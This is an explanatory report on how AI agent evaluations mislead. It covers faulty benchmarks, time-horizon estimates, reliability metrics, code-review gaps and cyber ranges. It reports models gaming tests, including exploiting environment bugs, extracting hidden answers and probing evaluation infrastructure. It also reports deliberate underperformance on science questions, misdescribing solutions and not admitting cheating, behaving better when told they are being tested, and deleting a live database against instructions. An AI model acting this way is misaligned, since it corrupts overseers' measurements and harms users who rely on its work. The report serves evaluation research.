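A model may also refuse a task it could do. AISI found that it had been underestimating models' cyber abilities because some ended the test abruptly or stopped engaging with the task, and the scorer counted both as failures. Kirgis and colleagues also cite tests by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. In those tests, OpenAI's o3 model deliberately answered science questions badly because it expected a penalty for doing too well.

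These faults can affect scores more than the differences between models that a benchmark is meant to measure. Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, where an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer under a written company policy. In nine tasks, the answer key conflicted with the policy, so an agent that followed the rules could fail. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. Across 13 models, the average share of tasks completed on all five attempts was 20.8%. Removing the faulty tasks raised it to 40.0%, which implies that agents passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks on all five attempts.

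The correction may have raised the score somewhat too much, because the search concentrated on failed runs. An equally careful search for undeserved passes might have lowered it.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Cheating has done its most visible damage to METR's time horizon estimates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. (A geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does.) For the remaining tasks, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

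p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1 and about a tenth of h if β is 0.6.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire than for an experienced employee.

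The evidence is weakest for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take eight hours or more and none takes longer than 30, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR (2026) also says that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. It considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

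Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler's (2026) LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested what happens if the human times are wrong. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time of the trend moved by less than 10% in every variation tested. A release decision concerns a single model, whose horizon is therefore much less certain than the trend.

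Faulty tasks distort results most when an assessor wants to measure high reliability. METR (2026) points out that if broken tasks capped every model's success rate at 98%, its method would estimate a 99% time horizon of zero for every model.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on this suite before its general release. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in the same type of scaffold. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs.

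| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

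An agent's measured success rate depends on how the evaluator counts runs in which it cheated. Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task properly four times, fails without cheating twice, and passes by cheating four times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator drops those runs (four out of six), and 80% if cheating counts as success.

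The 40% is the relevant figure for a customer who needs legitimate work, but it may understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have solved the task properly on some of the runs where it cheated. The 67% is the success rate on the runs where the agent kept to the rules. It is a fair estimate of the agent's ability without cheating only if the agent was as likely to cheat on runs it would otherwise have passed as on runs it would otherwise have failed. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, 67% is too high. The 80% is how often the agent passes by any means when these particular loopholes exist. Without them, it would have passed between 40% and 80% of these runs, and the data cannot narrow the range.

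The range was far wider for GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the curve. The two higher estimates also come from extending the curve well beyond the longest task in the suite. For example, if an agent passed 80% of 20-hour tasks and β were 0.6, the formula would give a horizon of about 200 hours, although nobody had tested the agent on tasks close to that length.

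Whether cheating counts as failure or success can also reverse a comparison between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol with cheating as failure, is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* puts at 16 hours or more. At 270 hours, with cheating as success, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of both. The two estimates were closer for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, at 5.7 hours and about 13 hours, according to gentic.news. They differed by a factor of 2.3. For GPT-5.6 Sol the factor was about 24 or more.

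None of the three figures would settle how risky the model is, even if it were exact. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, and METR wanted to know whether the model could fully automate AI research. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. A long time horizon on METR's tasks would be a warning sign, but it would not prove that a model could run a research programme.

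METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the Critical threshold. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. This evidence is reasonable but weaker than a direct measurement. The scores came from the company whose model was being assessed, and the trend is least reliable for a model that jumps ahead of it, the kind most important to catch.

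OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR has since used other kinds of evidence. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested the model on five difficult tasks over ten business days and asked whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not intend the work to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. In November, its next update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

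### Cheating in AISI's cyber tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covers capture-the-flag tasks. Since these tasks require hacking, AISI counts an action as cheating only if it is outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. Examples include searching the internet for the solution, attacking a system that is not the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat, and its use of the word does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

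All five models in the analysis tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Share of runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, the margin of error on GPT-5.4's rate is about three percentage points either way, even if the runs are independent. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is probably too large for that.

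AISI used another language model as a monitor, which read each run's reasoning and actions and labelled both the whole run and its individual steps. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples of cheating that staff had found by hand. The monitor may still miss cases, so AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds.

The rates count attempts to cheat, many of which may have failed, so they do not show how much cheating would have raised the scores. AISI's staff also read transcripts from all its published capability evaluations, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

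Simpler ways of detecting cheating worked badly. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not help either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

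One of the most serious attempts began when AISI accidentally misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. The model tried to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure from an outside service, which set off a security alert but caused no damage. A pass-or-fail score would have recorded only a failed task, without showing that the task was broken or that the model had attempted an intrusion.

### Is cheating a sign of ability?

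Some people argue that an agent that succeeds by a route the designers overlooked has still shown ability, and that evaluators shouldn't dictate its methods. This argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where much of the skill is finding unforeseen weaknesses and a real attacker can use any weakness that works.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere. They accept that looking up answers or exploiting a scorer shows some ability, possibly an important one, but often not the one the test measures. An agent that finds a published solution has shown that it can search the web. Its pass does not predict whether it will succeed against a target without a published solution. A successful attack on the evaluation software, however, is evidence of offensive skill, and an assessor who records it only as a failed run leaves out the most relevant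 finding.

How often a model tries to cheat is better evidence of propensity. AISI found that cheating rates did not rise or fall clearly with capability, and it attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. A later result in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* fits this explanation. In a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that also found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat.

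METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact task instructions also affect how much cheating it observes. A model may therefore be able to find loopholes even if it rarely cheated in a test, or have been able to do the work honestly even if it cheated often.

Counting cheating as failure can be the less cautious choice when the claim is that a model lacks a capability. Although it removes undeserved passes, it also treats an agent that never tried to solve the task legitimately as if it had tried and failed. An assessor could report the standard score, the score with cheating counted as success, and a separate account of what each successful cheat required. If the model would cross a threshold under one score but not the other, the test has not shown that it is below the threshold.

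### What transcript review can repair

Reading transcripts works best for faults that leave a visible trace, such as a missing package, a refusal or a wrong answer key. The evaluator can fix the fault and run the task again, or rescore the run if the agent already gave a correct answer. Reading transcripts can also reveal differences between models that don't show up in the scores. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed 13 τ-Bench tasks in which the simulated customer pressed for something the policy forbade. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar scores for consistent success.

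Reviewers do not always agree on what counts as a fault. Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25 of the 50 τ-Bench tasks by hand. A team at Amazon had separately flagged 24, including 20 of the same tasks. GPT-5, working as an automated reviewer, found 23 of the 25 but also flagged 12 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 but also flagged nine such tasks. By this standard, the automated reviewers missed few faulty tasks but flagged too many sound ones to be trusted to decide which results to discard. METR accordingly uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and has several people review those runs before it changes a score. METR (2026) describes improvements to automated monitors that also look for deliberate underperformance.

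Review takes time, which is scarce before a release. A time horizon evaluation involves roughly 1,000 runs and typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, including repairs to tasks and infrastructure. AISI warns that faster release cycles may leave outside evaluators too little time for the checks that high confidence requires. Kirgis and colleagues accept that reading transcripts of a million tokens is expensive, but argue that reading a few closely is worth more than spending the same money on extra runs.

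METR knew which GPT-5.6 Sol runs involved cheating, but reading them could not show how the model would have done without the loopholes, because it had made no honest attempt in those runs. To find out, METR would have to close the loopholes or give clearer instructions, then run the tasks again. New runs may expose new loopholes, especially with more capable agents.

Reviewers also cannot correct for cheating that they fail to recognise. For the tentative study *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) skimmed runs of Claude Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had marked as cheating. peralice at first thought the grader was wrong because the model's account of its work was convincing, but closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions. In one test environment, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt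 opened with a line telling it that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

METR had raised a similar concern in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR said it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It does not think a conventional pre-release test can rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

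## Why benchmark scores overstate everyday reliability

An agent that completes 80% of its benchmark tasks may still be hard to rely on, even if evaluators have closed the loopholes, repaired the answer keys and checked that every pass was legitimate. The average doesn't show whether the agent would give the same result tomorrow, or if the request were worded a little differently. Users also depend on whether the agent gives any warning before it gets something wrong, and on whether a typical failure is a misnamed folder or a deleted shared drive, which the average also leaves out.

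Two agents might each handle 60% of an airline's refund requests correctly. One always gets domestic tickets right and international tickets wrong. The other has a 60% chance of getting any given request right. The airline can restrict the predictable agent to domestic tickets, but staff have to check everything the other one does.

### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four groups of metrics, based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. The first version came out in February 2026, and the final version covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

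| Group | What a user wants to know | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the same request lead to the same result? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does the agent cope with small changes? | Tool failures, altered data formats, reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence warn of failure? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
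| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, harm severity |

The researchers tested agents on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and on the 26 airline tasks in τ-Bench that have no known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also tested it with reworded instructions, changed data formats and tools that failed at random 20% of the time. After finishing, the agent rated its own confidence, and a separate language model checked whether it had broken any rules.

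The formula for outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task t. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures. Four out of five scores 0.36, and three out of five scores 0.04. In the airline example, the predictable agent would score 1 and the erratic one 0.04 if each attempted every request a very large number of times. Five runs per task flatter an erratic agent, because some tasks come out unanimous by luck. The erratic agent would average about 0.23, and even a coin toss would average 0.2.

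According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the formula in the first version wrongly gave a score of 0 to any task without a unanimous result, so four successes in five attempts scored no better than a near-even split. Outside readers spotted the mistake, and the researchers corrected it. They also closed three routes by which agents could find the answers to the GAIA benchmark.

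An agent can score high on consistency while failing most of its tasks. In Princeton University's evaluation on τ-Bench, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, had an outcome consistency of 0.76, close to GPT-5.2's 0.80. But Haiku's consistency came mostly from failing the same tasks repeatedly, since it completed only 20.5% of the tasks, compared with 60.3% for GPT-5.2.

For predictability, the main measure is based on the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities:

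P = 1 − (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

Here N is the number of attempts, cᵢ is the agent's stated confidence on attempt i, from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate, and it scores 0.79. But its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check. If it instead stated 95% when it was right and 30% when it was wrong, it would score 0.97. Discrimination separately measures how well confidence distinguishes successes from failures. It is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

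The Brier measure also rewards accuracy. An agent that always reports total confidence gets a P equal to its success rate. Some of the progress in predictability may therefore come from agents being right more often rather than from better warnings that they might fail.

The safety score is calculated by multiplying the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. On τ-Bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of tasks with an average severity of 0.70, which gives a score of 0.55. GPT-5.2 broke one in 5% of tasks with an average severity of 0.63, which gives 0.97. Nearly all of the difference comes from how often the models broke rules, since their violations were about equally serious on average, although GPT-5.2's average is based on only a handful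 of cases.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. An agent that behaved well 99% of the time and did catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% could look excellent on average.

### Accuracy rose much faster than reliability

Over two years of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-Bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where Princeton University found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

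That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a third of the reliability score is robustness, on which every agent already had at least 0.84 and so had little room to improve. The individual metrics are better evidence. The least accurate agent and GPT-5.5, which has an accuracy of 71.1%, both have a consistency score of 0.72. The most accurate agent has a discrimination score of 0.54, so its confidence hardly distinguishes its successes from its failures.

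Newer models are better calibrated and break fewer rules, although incorrect charges and refunds remain the most common violation. Most models also handled failing tools and altered data formats well. Rewording the request caused more trouble, which is odd because a person would handle new phrasing more easily than a broken tool. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs.

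Reliability also depends on the kind of work. Princeton University gives GPT-5.5 a consistency score of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other, so a company cannot assume that an agent that is consistent at one job will be consistent at another.

The study used only one scaffold per benchmark. Where the models allowed it, the researchers also turned off the randomness in how a model chooses its words, so the same agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. Inconsistency has persisted in stronger models released since then. In Li and colleagues' repeated runs of business tasks, even Claude Opus 5 completed many tasks on some attempts but not on all twenty.

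### What happens when accuracy is nearly perfect

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy because agents are far from 100% accuracy on realistic work. They accept that a separate measure would be unnecessary at 100%, since an agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repaired CORE-Bench, which tests agents on reproducing published research, by fixing faulty tasks and removing shortcuts. On the resulting 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and the next four each scored 97.4%. The researchers then ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times each in the Codex scaffold and asked for a confidence rating at the end of every run.

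The more accurate agents were also more consistent, both in their results and in the number of tokens they used. The consistency in results follows partly from arithmetic, because an agent with an average success rate of 93% cannot have an outcome consistency below about 0.74, while one with a rate of 60% could score as low as 0.04. On consistency, then, the objection is right about agents with success rates near 100%.

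The agents passed 93% of the runs but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%, and no agent's confidence distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones better than chance. Agents were less confident when commands had failed during a run, but failed commands were unrelated to whether the final answer was right. If a company had staff check every low-confidence result, they would spend a lot of time on correct work and be no more likely to catch errors than if they checked results at random. Each agent failed only about 14 runs, so the estimates of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones are rough, but the underconfidence is too large to be due to chance.

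An agent can get the same score in two scaffolds while failing different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. If a company changes the scaffold after testing, the agent may start failing at work it used to do correctly, even though its score stays the same.

### Code that passes the tests and fails review

All these measures rely on the benchmark's own definition of success. In software, success usually means that the code passes automated tests, but a project's maintainers also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and doesn't break anything else.

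*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes an extreme case. A coding agent made a database about six times faster, and the database passed its tests, but it no longer stored any data. The test data followed a pattern, so the new code calculated the expected values instead of retrieving them. Nobody had written down that the database must store users' data.

In March 2026, METR published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a study of how often ordinary passes fall short. METR recruited four active maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 code changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-Bench bug-fixing tasks. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written each change. They decided whether they would merge it into the project's main code and, if not, why. Some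 of the changes they rejected were merely untidy, while others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the bug.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent either. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% is corrected to 50%. The correction assumes that maintainers reject good work by agents as often as good work by people.

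On average, the test score was 34.9 percentage points higher than the acceptance rate before the correction and 24.2 points higher after it. These figures imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% with the correction. So maintainers would reject about 60% of the passing changes, or a little over 40% after the correction, which METR summarizes as "roughly half".

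The correction is uncertain because it rests on only 47 changes. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty. But a gap remains across the whole range, and METR found a similar gap when it counted a change as good enough if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

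The standard for success also greatly affects time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when METR counted passing the tests as success, and about 8 minutes when it required the maintainers' acceptance. Neither figure is precise because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but METR is confident that the tests overstate the horizon by a large amount. It is much less sure whether the gap is growing. The acceptance rate improved more slowly than the test score, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

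METR does not treat the result as the limit of what the agents can do. Each agent submitted one attempt and could not revise it after feedback, as a human contributor normally would. METR thinks better prompting and elicitation could fix many of the remaining problems. The study did favor the agents in one way, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and smaller study from 2025, had similar results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers examined 15 of its changes and found none ready to merge, including four that had passed all the tests. METR estimated that those four needed an average of 26 minutes' more work, while the tasks had originally taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. An agent's work can therefore save considerable time even when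 it isn't ready to use.

### How large the gap is now

The newest model in the March study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. As of late November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a running list of its less formal research, included no repeat of the study with newer models. The closest evidence comes from newer benchmarks that include maintainers' standards in their grading.

*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task writing requests and grading criteria for projects they maintain. The requests leave some things unsaid, so an agent may have to notice, for instance, that the bug it was asked to fix also occurs in a neighbouring part of the code. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and the rest get a weighted score. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored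 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These scores are not merge rates, and Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* treats the share of solutions that clear every blocking criterion as a separate measure. The benchmark's standard may also be stricter than a real project's. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, often because Cognition's review had found subtle faults in the accepted change.

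*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) reports higher scores for the same two models, 67.3% and 63.7%, on 100 tasks that practising engineers wrote for large codebases. The benchmark gives partial credit, and its must-pass criteria cover faults that would make a maintainer refuse to merge the code. On 80 of the tasks, none of the seven models tested earned full credit on all five runs. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), which used private company code, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score, 38.8%, though on only ten tasks.

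The best current agents therefore often fall short of a maintainer's standard on difficult work. None of these benchmarks has a published tests-only score for the same attempts, so we still don't know how far tests alone would have overstated the agents' performance. Pigott also selected tasks that current models find hard, so the scores are weak evidence of how agents perform on routine fixes. The finding that half of passing changes would be rejected is based on models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody has shown whether it holds for the models of late 2026.

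Acceptance by a maintainer is an imperfect standard too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that agents wrote to make software run faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine gave no significant speedup or made the software slower, and nearly half changed how the software behaved on inputs that the agents' tests never reached. Maintainers can merge a change that doesn't do what its description promises, so even a true merge rate could overstate how often an agent's work is right.

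### Safety claims that depend on competence

The gap matters for risk assessment because some arguments for release assume that the agent will do something well. A developer might argue that an agent will keep to its limits, that it will stop and ask when it is unsure, or that a customer can trust it with access to email, payments or a live database. Clean, well-specified tests are a risk for these arguments because they make the agent look more dependable than it will be, whereas weak tests undermine claims that an agent is unable to do something.

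Whether an agent keeps to its limits depends partly on its propensity to do so, but the agent must also recognise, every time, that a rule applies. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. Small failure rates also add up. GPT-5.2 broke a rule in about 5% of the airline tasks. At that rate, it would have about a 65% chance of breaking at least one rule in 20 tasks, if the tasks were independent.

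An agent with a perfect test record may still commit violations in everyday use. If it completes n independent runs without a violation, its true violation rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Five runs on each of 26 tasks make 130 runs, so a clean record would be compatible with a rate of about 2.3%. The actual upper limit is higher, because repeated runs of the same task are not independent. These figures also don't account for attackers, whom the reliability framework leaves out. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to a government consultation, stresses that agents are inconsistent and brittle even when nobody is trying to make them fail.

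The claim that an agent will stop when it is unsure has the least support. It requires discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks it will get wrong, which has improved little and was no better than chance on CORE-Bench. Good calibration is not enough, because an agent could be right about its overall error rate and still go ahead with the transactions it is about to get wrong. To test the claim, an assessor would have to count how many of its failures the agent flagged beforehand and how much correct work it interrupted.

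When deciding what an agent may do, the worst plausible failure matters more than the typical one. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, and benchmarks with a few dozen or a few hundred tasks cannot measure anything that rare. The reliability an agent needs also depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output, but is unacceptable if its actions take effect immediately. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a closed-off pilot to real work, and raise those minimums as it gains autonomy.

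A developer who cannot show that an agent is this dependable can base the safety claim on limits on what the agent can do. Lorica recommends removing credentials, blocking network access and requiring approval for consequential actions, because a prompt that tells an agent to be careful does not block any action. An assessor can then test whether the limits work, which is easier than predicting whether the agent will always follow the prompt.

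## What simulated cyberattacks show about real ones

Cyber tests can overestimate or underestimate how well an agent would do in a real attack, and sometimes a single experiment does both. An agent may succeed because the simulated network is easier to attack than a real one, or fail because the evaluators gave it less time, money or help than a criminal would. AISI has run into both problems with its cyber ranges.

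### How AISI scores an attack

AISI built the ranges because capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, explains that a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines and can take experts days or weeks. A range called The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from a first survey of the network to full control. AISI counts the steps an agent completes within 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues add that the agents learned whether they had finished but got no signal of partial progress.

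AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step simulated attack. An earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, put the figure at 14 hours, so the comparison with human experts is rough. Some steps also take much longer than others. The best run at the time of that paper completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps accounted for only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours (43%). A step count can therefore make an unfinished attack look closer to completion than it is.

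With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. No model had finished the range until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 with the same larger token budget.

The average of 22 steps describes those ten attempts poorly. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have stopped after about 18 on average. A company under attack would care much more about the three full takeovers than about the average.

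Ten attempts also leave the success rate very uncertain, since three successes are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. Differences of this size could be due to chance, although all three models could clearly complete the attack.

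### Why The Last Ones is easier than a real network

In AISI's April test, the range had no active defenders and none of the defensive software that many companies run, and Mythos Preview was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI had also directed the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had such access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

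In an unmonitored network, a conspicuous failed attempt uses up only an agent's tokens, but in a monitored one it might also get the agent thrown out. Suppose an attack includes 200 visible actions, each with a 1% chance that the defenders notice and stop the attack. The agent would then finish only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰), even if it always succeeded when nobody was watching. These numbers are invented, and real alarms are not independent of one another, but the example shows how an agent with a perfect score on an undefended range could still have a low success rate against a competent security team.

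The effect of real alarms is less clear. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a copy of the institute's own research platform, with the same defences as the live version. AISI gave the models an ordinary researcher's access and told them to try to reach data that a researcher should not see. One model found a previously unknown five-step route for less than £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. More advanced monitoring identified some of the aggressive behaviour as anomalous, but an alert helps only if someone acts on it before the agent finishes.

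An assessor can't assume that a real company would have caught the agent. When models reviewed the platform's source code during the exercise, they also rated many problems as high or critical that an experienced engineer found less serious or impossible to exploit. An assessor who counted those reports would have overrated the models.

The best evidence that simulated networks without defenders inflate results comes from the security company Irregular, which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. Astra scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for Sol. The newer model was better at breaking in but barely better at avoiding detection, which an undefended network doesn't require.

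### Why the score may still be too low

The April result may also have understated Mythos Preview's ability. The model was still improving when it reached the token cap, and AISI expected it to get further with more tokens. In the institute's earlier paper, raising the cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the operator.

A real attacker can also step in when an agent gets stuck, whereas the agents in AISI's ranges work alone. In the cloud exercise, a security researcher who steered a model by hand found the same five-step route as the autonomous agent, so human help was not essential there. This is only weak evidence about how much such help matters. AISI found that both methods gave more conclusive results than the automated code review, which took much less effort to set up.

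Safer testing may also lower scores. In July, AISI discovered that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one test. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened controls on that access. An agent that cannot look things up online during a test may do worse than it would in a criminal's hands.

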